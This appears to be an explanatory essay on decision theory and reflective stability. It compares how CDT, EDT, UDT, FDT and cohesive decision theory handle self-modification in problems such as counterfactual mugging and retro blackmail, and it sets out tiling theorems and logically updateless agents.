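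David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him about EDT but think he chose the wrong example. Lewis relied on Newcomb's problem, where FDT and some other theories give the same answer as EDT. Evidential blackmail is better evidence for his complaint because FDT and CDT, unlike EDT, both recommend refusing to pay.

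### After the coin has landed

Unlike the previous problems, counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, is a problem for both theories. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega, a powerful being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

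Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Both a CDT agent and an EDT agent would bind themselves to pay if they could do so before Omega made its prediction. Without such a commitment, a CDT agent that sees the coin land heads refuses, because paying causes it to lose $10 and brings nothing in return. An EDT agent also refuses, because it now gives tails a probability of zero, so paying can't raise its expected winnings from tails.

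The reversal happens because the agent updates, meaning that it discards the possibilities its observations rule out before it chooses. CDT and EDT agents both do this. Counting non-causal correlations does not help, since the EDT agent counts all of them and still refuses. Updating is also why an EDT agent takes both boxes when they are transparent and why, like a CDT agent, it pays in the counterfactual blackmail case once the virus is in place.

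| Problem | CDT agent, at the time | EDT agent, at the time | Either agent, binding itself early enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's Soda | Eats vanilla | Eats chocolate | Eats vanilla |
| Evidential blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Leaves the $1,000 |
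| Counterfactual blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Updating explains the EDT agent's reversals in the last four rows, but not its reversal in Newcomb's Soda, where the agent learns nothing between the early decision and the late one. In that case, the soda starts to influence the agent, so the agent's choice becomes evidence about the soda. An EDT agent can therefore be unstable for two reasons: it conditions on what it has observed, and it treats its own act as evidence about whatever influenced the act.

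Updating is often harmless. In a variant of the mugging from Demski and colleagues, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some demonstration flips before the one that counts. Updating on these flips costs the agent money only when its reward depends on what it would have done after seeing different ones. Suppose the agent sees the flips and concludes that heads has a probability of 95%. In one version, Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same flips. A policy of paying after such flips is then worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the best policy takes account of the flips and refuses. It pays only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the demonstrations it might have seen. The best policy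 then ignores the flips and always pays.

Some evidential theorists would rather keep updating and accept the consequences. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for an EDT agent that updates even on evidence about its own place in the world. In the mugging, such a theorist can say that the $45 was a correct estimate before the toss but that the agent now knows more, so paying would mean giving away $10 for the sake of an outcome it knows did not happen.

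### Retro blackmail again

Soares and Fallenstein argue at length that CDT is unstable under self-modification, then add in one sentence that they think EDT is too, "for similar reasons". They are right about updating, since both theories condition on what the agent has observed, as they point out elsewhere in the paper. But their main example against CDT does not work against EDT.

In retro blackmail, a CDT agent declines the patch that would make it refuse to pay, because it can't influence what the researcher's copy of its original code does. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy, which runs the same code and faces the same question. If it installs the patch, it can infer that the copy has too, so the researcher won't blackmail it and it will lose nothing. It can likewise infer that declining means losing $100 million, because the copy will have declined as well.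 The EDT agent therefore installs the patch, and would pay up to $100 million to do so, even though the researcher got the code first. It would prefer to stay able to pay only if it already knew that the virus was in place.

A CDT agent can stop wanting a useful patch once somebody has copied its code, while an EDT agent can still want the patch after the prediction, as long as it hasn't seen the result.

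### The tickle defense

Many defenders of EDT would dispute part of this, because they think that an agent with enough self-knowledge learns little or nothing from its own acts. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply in 1984. Yudkowsky explains it with an imaginary gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum. Gum protects against the abscesses, which kill 89% of chewers with the gene and 99% of non-chewers with it. Yet chewers die more often overall, because most of them have the gene. EDT seems to advise against chewing, since it is evidence of having the gene. But an agent that notices a craving for gum (the "tickle") already has that evidence. Chewing then tells it nothing more about its genes, so it may as well chew for the protection.

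Yudkowsky made the desire in Newcomb's Soda subconscious, so the agent has no craving to notice. Eells had a further reply, the meta-tickle defense, in which the agent treats its tentative decision as evidence and reconsiders. Suppose an agent leans toward chocolate and concludes from this that it drank the Chocolate Soda with probability c. If eating the chocolate would add no further evidence, chocolate is worth c × $1,000,000 and vanilla is worth $1,000 more, so the agent switches to vanilla. This lowers c, but vanilla is still better by $1,000, so the agent stays with it. It would have bound itself to the same choice beforehand, so the instability is gone. Yudkowsky objects that the procedure is complicated and is not guaranteed to end.

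Yudkowsky and Soares concede that EDT's defenders can fairly object to the best-known problem of this type, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The problem makes sense only if the agent lives among people who decide differently and doesn't know that it differs from them. Newcomb's Soda has a similar weakness. The 90% figures describe earlier subjects whose soda influenced their choice, and an agent that would eat chocolate after either soda has no reason to apply those figures to itself.

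The tickle defense also applies to Newcomb's problem. Once the agent has noticed which way it leans, its estimate of whether the opaque box is full is fixed, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Eells accepted this result. According to Yudkowsky, most decision theorists at the time thought that taking both boxes was rational and counted the result in the defense's favor. But an EDT agent that will take both boxes on Friday has the same reason as a CDT agent to rewrite itself on Monday, so the self-knowledge that makes it stable in the soda case makes it unstable in Newcomb's problem.

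In evidential blackmail, the defense doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and knows that it is going to pay. The researcher predicts the act, not the inclination behind it. If the agent leaned toward paying but then refused, the researcher would have foreseen the refusal, and the message would mean that there was a scandal. The agent refuses only if it assigns paying a probability of exactly zero, and then it cannot evaluate paying.

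The effect of self-knowledge in retro blackmail depends on how closely the copy matches the agent. Suppose the two share an inclination, but each may independently act against it by mistake at the last moment. Once the agent has noticed its inclination, it learns nothing more about the copy from its final choice. If r is the probability it gives to the copy declining the patch, installing costs an expected r × $150 million and declining costs r × $100 million, so it leans toward declining. That inclination is evidence that the copy leans the same way, which raises r. The agent ends up declining, nearly certain that the copy declines too, and loses $100 million like a CDT agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's case, however, the copy's final answer always matches the agent's, regardless of their earlier inclinations. The agent's choice is therefore still evidence about the copy's, and the EDT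 agent accepts the patch.

### Son-of-EDT

Soares and Fallenstein derive a successor only for CDT, but an EDT agent can choose one in the same way. It considers every policy π that it could install at time t and picks the one whose installation would be the best news. The successor then follows the policy with the highest value of

Son-of-EDT: Σ P_t(o | π installed at t) × U(o)

P_t again stands for the agent's beliefs at time t. The formula for Son-of-CDT replaces the condition with "do(π at t)", so only Son-of-EDT takes account of correlations between the policy and events before t. Son-of-CDT therefore takes both boxes if the predictor relied on a scan from before the rewrite. An EDT agent would regard a policy of taking both boxes in that case as bad news about the prediction, so Son-of-EDT takes one box.

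Son-of-EDT also depends on when the rewrite happens, because P_t already includes everything the agent has observed by then. Two EDT agents with the same goals, each facing its own counterfactual mugging, can therefore produce different successors. If the first gets access to its code before seeing how the coin landed, its successor pays Omega on heads, but if the second gets access after seeing heads, its successor refuses. In the soda case, an agent that rewrites itself before the soda starts to influence it produces a successor that eats vanilla. After that, the soda may influence the rewrite as well, and without the tickle defense the agent would treat installing a vanilla rule as bad news.

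An EDT agent's beliefs about its own future behavior can also keep it from making a useful change. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that must choose between $1 and $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike it and reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. If the agent is nearly certain that it will take the $1, it believes that it would take the $100 only if a ray had hit it. Taking the $100 then looks like a loss of $900, so it takes the $1, as it expected to. Similarly, an EDT agent convinced that it would edit its code only if its hardware were failing would treat making even an excellent edit as evidence of a failure, so it wouldn't make the edit. It would pass a test of reflective consistency because of its beliefs about itself. A CDT agent would make the edit, because editing its code wouldn't cause the hardware to fail.

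Yudkowsky claims that an evidential agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. He may expect this because the earlier the agent rewrites itself, the less it has observed, and the closer P_t in the formula is to its prior. If it rewrote itself before observing anything, it would rank policies by their expected utility under its prior, conditional on each policy, as UDT does.

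## Is updateless decision theory stable?

CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves because they foresee choosing later by a standard they do not accept now. A UDT agent ranks policies by the same prior before and after every observation, so its preferred policy does not change. It has no use for a precommitment, because it would follow that policy anyway.

A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the advantage. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent would keep the money, because it gains nothing by paying once it is in the city. It knows this in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay. The driver rescues it only if she misjudges it, and its expected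 loss is about $990,000. It would sign a binding contract if one were available. A UDT agent uses its prior to compare the policies of paying and not paying. Paying has an expected loss of $10,990, so the agent pays, even though it is already safe in the city.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who use this case to argue for FDT, point out that precommitment takes foresight and often resources. A CDT agent has to see a problem coming and prepare for it in time, while a UDT agent can face a problem it has never thought about and work out on the spot what it would have committed to do. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing Newcomb's transparent boxes, because it will take both boxes if it sees the million. A UDT agent doesn't need a blindfold, because it can see the million and still leave the $1,000.

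*UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives AI researchers a practical reason to care about stability. If a system will predictably replace its decision procedure as soon as it can, the work that went into the original is wasted, and researchers would do better to study procedures that a system would keep.

### Two ideas in one theory

Soares and Fallenstein identify two separate ideas in UDT. One is to choose a policy before taking any observation into account. The other is to treat the choice as the output of an algorithm, so that supposing a different choice means supposing a different output wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm.

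An updateless version of CDT shows what policy selection achieves by itself. This agent ranks policies by what adopting each one would cause, picks the best, and then does what that policy prescribes for its observation. It does well in counterfactual blackmail because it adopts a policy of refusing without first having to rewrite itself, and the researcher can see this in its current code.

In retro blackmail, the researcher relies on the agent's original code. Updateless CDT, like ordinary CDT, treats the instance he reasons about as beyond the agent's influence. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent cannot install a patch and only chooses how it would respond to the virus. A policy of paying then looks better if there is any chance that the instance would pay, because in that case the virus would come whatever the agent chose. The instance reasons the same way, so the researcher releases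 the virus and collects $100 million.

A UDT agent refuses because it supposes that its algorithm gives the same output in itself and in the instance. If that output is "refuse", the researcher holds back and the agent loses nothing. If it is "pay", the agent loses $100 million.

TDT treats the choice as an algorithm's output, but it updates on what the agent has observed. In counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent therefore refuses to pay after seeing heads, as an EDT agent does, although before the toss it would have bound itself to pay. So TDT also recommends changes to itself, even though it handles copies and ordinary predictions well.

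FDT includes both ideas. A CDT agent changes its probabilities when it observes something new, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, a new observation changes only which output the agent intervenes on, namely its output for the input it has just received. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that an FDT agent who can see a million dollars in a box therefore ignores the sight of the money in its calculation, and considers what would be in the box if FDT recommended one choice or the other.

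### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposed a theory that contains the first idea in a form closer to academic decision theory. He starts from what he calls a comprehensive strategy, a policy that assigns an act to every decision problem, where the problem includes the agent's current beliefs, its utilities and its options. His "cohesive" decision theory tells the agent to follow the strategy S with the highest value of

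Cohesive: Σ P₀(o | S) × U₀(o)

where P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. This is the evidential version. The causal version replaces the conditional probability with the probability that following S would bring about o. According to Meacham, the theory prescribes the acts that the agent would have bound herself to if she could, and it requires no willpower and no earlier plan.

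Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs rather than her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current beliefs, the question assumes that the standard theory is right. Current beliefs still count, because the strategy takes them as an input. If the best strategy is to carry an umbrella whenever one believes it is raining, an agent who has just learned that it is raining will carry one. He is less sure which beliefs should count as initial. Using the first beliefs the agent ever had seems arbitrary to him, and he prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence.

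The causal version of cohesive decision theory shares the weakness of updateless CDT. Meacham notes that if Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, even a CDT agent that can bind itself will take both boxes. A causal cohesive agent does what that agent would bind itself to do, so it also takes both. An evidential cohesive agent takes one, because following a one-boxing strategy is evidence that the predictor expected one-boxing. For the same reason, it refuses the retro blackmailer without needing a theory of algorithms. It would act differently from an FDT agent if its strategy were correlated with something that doesn't depend on its algorithm, such as a gene that causes both a disease and a preference for certain strategies.

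| Theory | Chooses without updating | Treats the choice as an algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, EDT | No | No |
| TDT | No | Yes |
| Updateless CDT, cohesive decision theory | Yes | No |
| UDT, FDT | Yes | Yes |

Meacham concludes that cohesive decision theory is "appropriately self-recommending", though he offers no general proof. He also warns that his test of self-recommendation assumes a rule uses only the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options, whereas cohesive decision theory uses initial ones. He therefore gives a second version of the theory that fits the test. It uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial beliefs might have been.

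One of his examples shows that a theory of this kind assumes the agent will carry out the policy it chooses. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory sends her to the bar, where she will probably drink. Choosing the best policy therefore makes precommitment unnecessary only for an agent that can count on carrying the policy out. An agent that doubts its later self can still benefit from precommitting, for example by locking the liquor cabinet.

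### Supposing a different output

The second idea is hard to make precise. Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt, proof-based UDT, for an agent in a world without chance. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. Taking each outcome in order, it checks its policies for a mathematical proof that the outcome follows if its algorithm outputs that policy. It adopts the first policy for which such a proof exists.

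The possible outcomes in retro blackmail are no loss, a loss of $100 million and a loss of $150 million. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to no loss, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. There is a proof that refusing leads to no loss, because the researcher's instance of the agent runs the same algorithm and would also refuse. So the agent refuses. It doesn't need to locate its copies beforehand, because it identifies them through the proof.

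The method can fail when someone applies it to another program. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low", although "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. One can prove that this program doesn't output "Medium". In logic, anything follows from a false supposition, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", it earns 3. The method may then name "Medium" as the program's best policy. An agent that uses the method on itself avoids this error. If it could prove that it would not choose a certain policy, it would then choose that policy, which would contradict the proof. But the method still requires determining whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, and it fails when outcomes are uncertain.

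Proof-based UDT therefore doesn't settle what would follow if an algorithm had a different output. The stability proofs described below don't settle this either, because they assume that the agent already has an expected utility for each policy it might turn out to have.

### One response at a time

Dai's first version of UDT, from 2009, now goes by the name UDT 1.0. When the agent observes *x*, it picks the act *a* with the highest value of

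UDT 1.0: Σ P(o | x → a) × U(o)

where "x → a" stands for "my policy responds to *x* with *a*", and P is the prior. The observation appears in the formula only to identify the response in question. The agent doesn't use it to rule anything out. In 2010, Dai replaced this with UDT 1.1, which ranks whole policies:

UDT 1.1: Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

In a comment on *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, Dai says he had assumed that an agent would follow the best overall strategy if it picked the best response to each input, until he found an apparent counterexample.

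Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-button game. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. She then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. She pays $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules throughout.

Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. Suppose the agent's prior treats the two presses as independent and gives probability g to the first being green. On the second turn, a UDT 1.0 agent values green at $10 × g and red at $5 × (1 − g), so it presses red if g is below one third. On the first turn, it reasons the same way about the second press. If its prior puts the probability of green below one third on both turns, it presses red twice and collects $5, and its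 low expectation of green turns out to be correct. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four possible policies and presses green twice, because that policy earns the most.

The agent fails only if it knows which turn it is on. If both turns looked the same, a single response would cover them both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green. It would also choose green if its prior gave probability 1 to the presses matching. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* compares the agent's responses in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. Such players can still settle into a Nash equilibrium, such as pressing red twice, where no player can do better by changing only her own choice, even though another combination of choices would be better for everyone.

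A UDT 1.0 agent with this prior has a reason to rewrite itself. Before the first turn, it would value an edit that made it press green both times at $10, compared with the roughly $5 it expects otherwise. On the first turn, it would equally welcome the option of pressing green and hardwiring green for the second. It has learned nothing that distorts its judgment, so this instability has a different source from the EDT agent's in counterfactual mugging. UDT 1.0 is unstable here because it fails to coordinate with itself, and it would naturally become UDT 1.1.

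### A proof for UDT 1.1

Writers had long expected that UDT agents would not need to modify themselves, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing this when they sketched several in March 2025. They call their results tiling theorems because each version of an agent passes a property on to the next, so the property repeats over time like a tile across a floor. In their terms, an earlier version of the agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later version when given the chance.

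Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only on what they can prove. The main obstacle was Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of logic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Such an agent therefore has trouble proving that a successor with the same logic will be right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that year that the obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

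In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to respond in a set way to certain other observations. Every such act has a sham version that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot that could alter its circuits with a soldering iron could also pretend to do so. To find a policy's *effective policy*, one replaces each self-modifying act with its sham version, writes in the responses that the real act would have forced, and repeats until no self-modifying acts remain.

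Suppose a robot will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. Its policy is to solder in a circuit on Monday that will make it take one box, and to take both boxes on Friday if it never soldered the circuit. Its effective policy is to pretend to solder on Monday and take one box on Friday. An outside observer could not tell the two policies apart. The model requires every policy to have exactly one effective policy, which excludes endless chains of edits and edits whose combined result depends on the order in which we work them out. It also assumes that edits never fail.

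The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A problem in which someone pays for real soldering but not for sham soldering would violate this assumption. It may or may not be reasonable to demand such fairness, but some assumption like it is necessary, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves.

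By Policy Fairness, any policy that includes self-modification has the same expected utility as its effective policy. The effective policy includes no self-modification, and the agent can choose it instead. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

A CDT agent can't use this argument. On Monday, it too would be happy with the effective policy, but it can't adopt that policy without an edit. On Friday, it will choose again with the prediction already made, and take both boxes. The UDT 1.1 agent can adopt the effective policy without an edit because on Friday it will still be following the policy it ranked highest.

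Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so the agent never makes a later decision that its earlier self had to trust. Real agents have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises, since even a powerful agent couldn't work out every response beforehand. Under the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had stated earlier, a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self or its successor will do. Such an agent has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor decides. Similarly, a person can have good reason to rely on a much stronger chess player even if she can't predict any of the player's moves.

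### Two proofs for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 suits the Vingean principle better because an agent using it chooses one response while still uncertain about its others. But as the buttons example shows, such an agent sometimes prefers to change its decision theory, so any theorem that UDT 1.0 is stable has to exclude those cases.

Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming what they call Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's responses, judged individually, must be at least as good as the agent's actual response. The button case violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet an agent that expects to press red on the other turn judges green the worse response on this one.

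The proof assumes Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Suppose that after some observation a UDT 1.0 agent strictly preferred a self-modifying act to every ordinary one, and so performed it. The effective version of the agent's actual policy is just as good overall, so by Policy Coordination the act that the effective version prescribes after this observation is at least as good as the self-modifying act. But the prescribed act is ordinary, which contradicts the supposition.

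Assuming Policy Coordination means assuming most of the conclusion. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The agent then trusts itself without having considered how it makes decisions.

Their second theorem for UDT 1.0 gives the agent some reasoning to do. It uses five assumptions.

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one observation, which is not the observation the agent is responding to now. It can't force a further self-modification.
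- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Performing a self-modifying act is worth as much as performing the sham version when the agent's policy already contains the response that the real act would force.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Consider the best pair of responses to two observations. If the agent knows the second response only as "whichever one belongs to the best pair", it still expects to do at least as well as if it could specify both responses itself.
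- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that its best response to the second observation, judged singly, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will always respond as UDT 1.0 prescribes, though it may not know what that response will be.

Suppose that on Monday the agent considers an edit that will force a certain choice on Friday. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the edit is worth as much as a sham edit by an agent that was going to make that choice anyway. The sham edit and the Friday choice together can't be worth more than the best pair of responses for Monday and Friday in which Monday's response is an ordinary act. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well as that pair if it supposes only that Friday's response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair. By Action Coordination, this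 is the response UDT 1.0 will select on Friday. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent was already certain that it would respond this way, so the supposition adds nothing to what it believes. The edit is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary act on Monday.

On Monday, the agent doesn't need to know whether it will take one box or two. It trusts its later choice because it knows the rule that will produce it. An appendix to the paper contains an earlier version of the theorem with a stricter coordination assumption, under which learning any one response never changes which other response is best. The later version requires the responses to fit together only at the best pair. Demski and colleagues consider this weaker requirement an improvement.

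They also acknowledge remaining weaknesses. The limit on self-modification is severe, since a real program could rewrite all of its responses at once. They expect that someone could relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to contradictions unless probability theory is adapted to allow this.

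Faith in Joint Argmax causes a different difficulty. It requires the agent's estimate of how well it will do to be at least as high as if it already knew which response it would pick. This is stronger than the widely accepted point that the best move is, by definition, as good as any other. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The assumption also allows the estimate to be too high, so it holds for an agent that overrates its future decisions. Such an agent would leave its code alone because of its overconfidence.

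### Consistent but not stable

Under all these theorems, the agent has no *strict* preference for modifying itself. This makes UDT reflectively consistent under their assumptions, but isn't enough to make it reflectively stable. Like the CDT agent in the proof by backward induction, a UDT 1.1 agent in a fair problem is indifferent between itself and a program that looks up the same responses in a table. The agent would stay as it was if editing itself lowered its utility even slightly, and would switch if the table raised its utility slightly by using less computation.

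An updateless agent is also indifferent to some changes in its behavior. If its prior gives an observation a probability of zero, and nobody's prediction depends on how the agent would respond to that observation, then all responses to it have the same effect on expected utility. The agent therefore has no objection to a successor that would respond differently.

Reflective consistency does not require both of the ideas in UDT either. The proof for UDT 1.1 needs only an agent that ranks whole policies by one fixed standard and a problem that is fair by that standard. The standard can be evidential, causal or logical. The same two steps therefore show that an updateless CDT agent has no strict preference for changing itself. It will approve of its own decision theory and go on paying the retro blackmailer.

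The proof works for any prior. An EDT agent that rewrites itself at time t effectively becomes a UDT 1.1 agent whose prior is whatever it believed at t. If one such agent rewrites itself before Omega's coin lands and another does so after seeing heads, each successor will approve of itself, and neither would agree to become the other.

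## What if an updateless agent cannot think everything through in advance?

The stability proofs for UDT assume that the agent has an expected utility for each policy or act it considers. A real agent has to calculate these utilities, and in doing so it learns mathematical facts it didn't know at the start. UDT's formula ranks policies without using the agent's observations, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do with the results of its own calculations.

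The difficulty appears in a version of counterfactual mugging where Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd it gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. To an agent that hasn't worked out the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, just as it did with the coin. Once the agent has worked out that the digit is even, paying seems only to lose it $10.

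Leaving observations out of the formula doesn't help, because the agent may work out the digit while ranking policies. The agent can't fall back on its prior either. In standard probability theory, every mathematical truth has a probability of 1 from the start, so a prior that obeyed the theory perfectly would give an odd digit a probability of 0. The agent therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled yet, and a way to decide which later discoveries to ignore.

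### Probabilities for unsettled mathematics

Researchers call this logical or computational uncertainty. Many of them handle it with logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains it as a stock market in mathematical sentences. Each day, the price of a sentence is the agent's probability that it is true. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving new theorems. The prices must prevent any trader with limited computing power from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

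Demski and colleagues explain why the requirement is so mild. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer an agent who breaks them a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose money. This assumes that the bookmaker sees every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, and anyone can lose money to a bookmaker who knows more than they do. Logical induction requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit, so the price of a sentence may be far from the truth for a long time.

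### A small computation that chooses a larger one

Garrabrant proposed making an agent updateless about mathematics by limiting how much it can compute before it chooses a policy. The agent uses whatever it can work out within that limit. It treats the results of harder calculations as observations, and its policy specifies an action for each way they might turn out.

Such a policy is equivalent to a program. A list of responses to possible results can be written as a program that does the calculations and looks up the response, and any program that outputs an action can be treated as a policy of running it and taking that action. So the agent uses a small early computation to choose the program it will run when it has more computing power.

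Abram Demski worked out a version with a logical inductor in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs the inductor briefly and picks the policy π with the highest value of

Early choice: Σ P_early(o | π) × U(o)

where P_early stands for the probabilities after the short run. It then runs the inductor for much longer and performs the act that π prescribes for the resulting probabilities. In the mugging with π, it pays Omega as long as the digit is too hard for the short run to settle.

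The early stage must be uncertain about the results of computations. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that failed because its agent was uncertain only about which logical theory it was in. An agent can be unsure which axioms are true and still work out the digit, since all the usual axioms for arithmetic give the same one.

Garrabrant then argued that this kind of updatelessness is the same as Son-of-X. An agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself uses the little it can compute early on to choose what it will run later. The later program carries out a policy that the agent chose before it learned the intervening mathematics, so the program is the updateless version of the early agent. It is also the successor that the early agent chose, which is the definition of Son-of-X. X is whatever rule the early agent uses to rank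 policies, so if that rule is EDT, the agent becomes Son-of-EDT.

This makes self-modification part of how the agent decides, rather than a sign that its theory has failed. The result also depends on when the agent starts choosing, as it did for Son-of-CDT and Son-of-EDT, because an agent that starts slightly later has already settled more mathematics and may choose a different program. Garrabrant had called Son-of-X unsatisfying because, to know what such an agent will do, one must first work out what X would turn itself into. The logically updateless agent has the same drawback, though Paul Christiano replied that anyone who trusts X's decisions should trust its choice of successor.

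Demski thinks the chosen program would probably have no reason to rewrite itself again. If it preferred another policy of similar speed, it could consult the inductor's beliefs about what that policy would do, and do the same. He hasn't proved this, and he would find the result disappointing anyway. The agent can go on thinking about the world, but it can reconsider its policy only if the policy it locked in at the start happens to allow it.

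### How long to think before choosing

Wei Dai, who had suggested a similar design in 2011 under the name UDT2, replied to Garrabrant with a dilemma. If the early stage is too short, the agent's probabilities for mathematical statements may be so unreliable that it commits to something terrible. If the stage is too long, the agent has already learned facts it should have ignored, and it does badly in bargaining with agents that can predict it.

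Suppose Omega asks for $10 if 7 × 8 is 56 and promises $100 if it is 54, on the usual condition. An early stage that stops before doing the multiplication might give 54 a probability of 10% and 56 a probability of 90%. Paying then has an expected value of 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $10, or $1, so the agent adopts a policy of paying. It loses $10 every time Omega makes the offer, and there is no possible world in which it collects the $100. Demski accepts this as a consequence of the method, since an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously if it is to pay in muggings based on easier calculations.

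Dai added that the dilemma could set off a harmful competition between developers of AI systems. Each developer would have a reason to give its system less early thinking time than would otherwise be best, so that the system could commit before the others.

Garrabrant answered that he would leave the length of the early stage open and try to prove that a long enough early stage does well on problems that come late enough. He granted that this would not solve the problem. Demski's results have the same limitation, since they describe the agent's long-run behavior and do not specify when a particular agent should stop and choose.

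Even with more time, an agent could not simply check every program it might become. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a checker that always reaches a verdict on proposed changes must sometimes accept a bad change or reject a good one, because a proposed program can behave differently depending on the verdict. An agent can check every proposal on a limited list against a limited test, but a series of changes that each pass can raise the test score while lowering true performance.

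### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher, more thinking costs the agent a million dollars. The agent has so much computing power that it can simulate the predictor step by step. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she can reason about its code in general terms.

Suppose the agent runs the simulation before it decides. It now knows whether the box is full, and it regards the predictor's choice as settled whatever it does, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, and she leaves the box empty. The agent is in much the same position as if the boxes were transparent, except that it has calculated what is in the box instead of looking. A UDT agent can disregard what it sees, but this calculation is part of its own deliberation.

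*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor, but the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor can prove that the agent's system of logic is sound, which the agent cannot prove from its own axioms. Proof-based UDT, the version that looks for proofs about what each policy would lead to, takes one box in one such case and both boxes in another.

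Demski's method solves the problem if the early stage is short enough. Suppose the predictor can compute for longer than the early stage but not as long as the whole agent, and fills the box if she is at least 95% confident of one-boxing. She can then reproduce the early stage and see which policy it chooses. The early stage doesn't yet know her prediction, but it can tell that she will respond to its choice, so it chooses a policy of one-boxing. The agent may later simulate her and learn that the box is full, but it still follows the policy. (It could do slightly better by taking both boxes a little less than 5% of the time.)

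In this design the agent doesn't need to bind itself, but an agent that simulates the predictor first does. If the predictor is always right, that agent would pay up to $999,000 before the simulation to commit itself to taking one box, and nothing afterward.

In another of Demski's examples, the early stage must not even know that the agent exists. A creator examined the agent's code and ran it only because she could predict that it would plant flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance but prefers it to never having existed. If the agent reasons that it already exists, it has no motive to plant anything. It can choose the policy that gets it created only if it chooses before working out whether the creator ran it, and it can't do that if she gives it sense data from the beginning.

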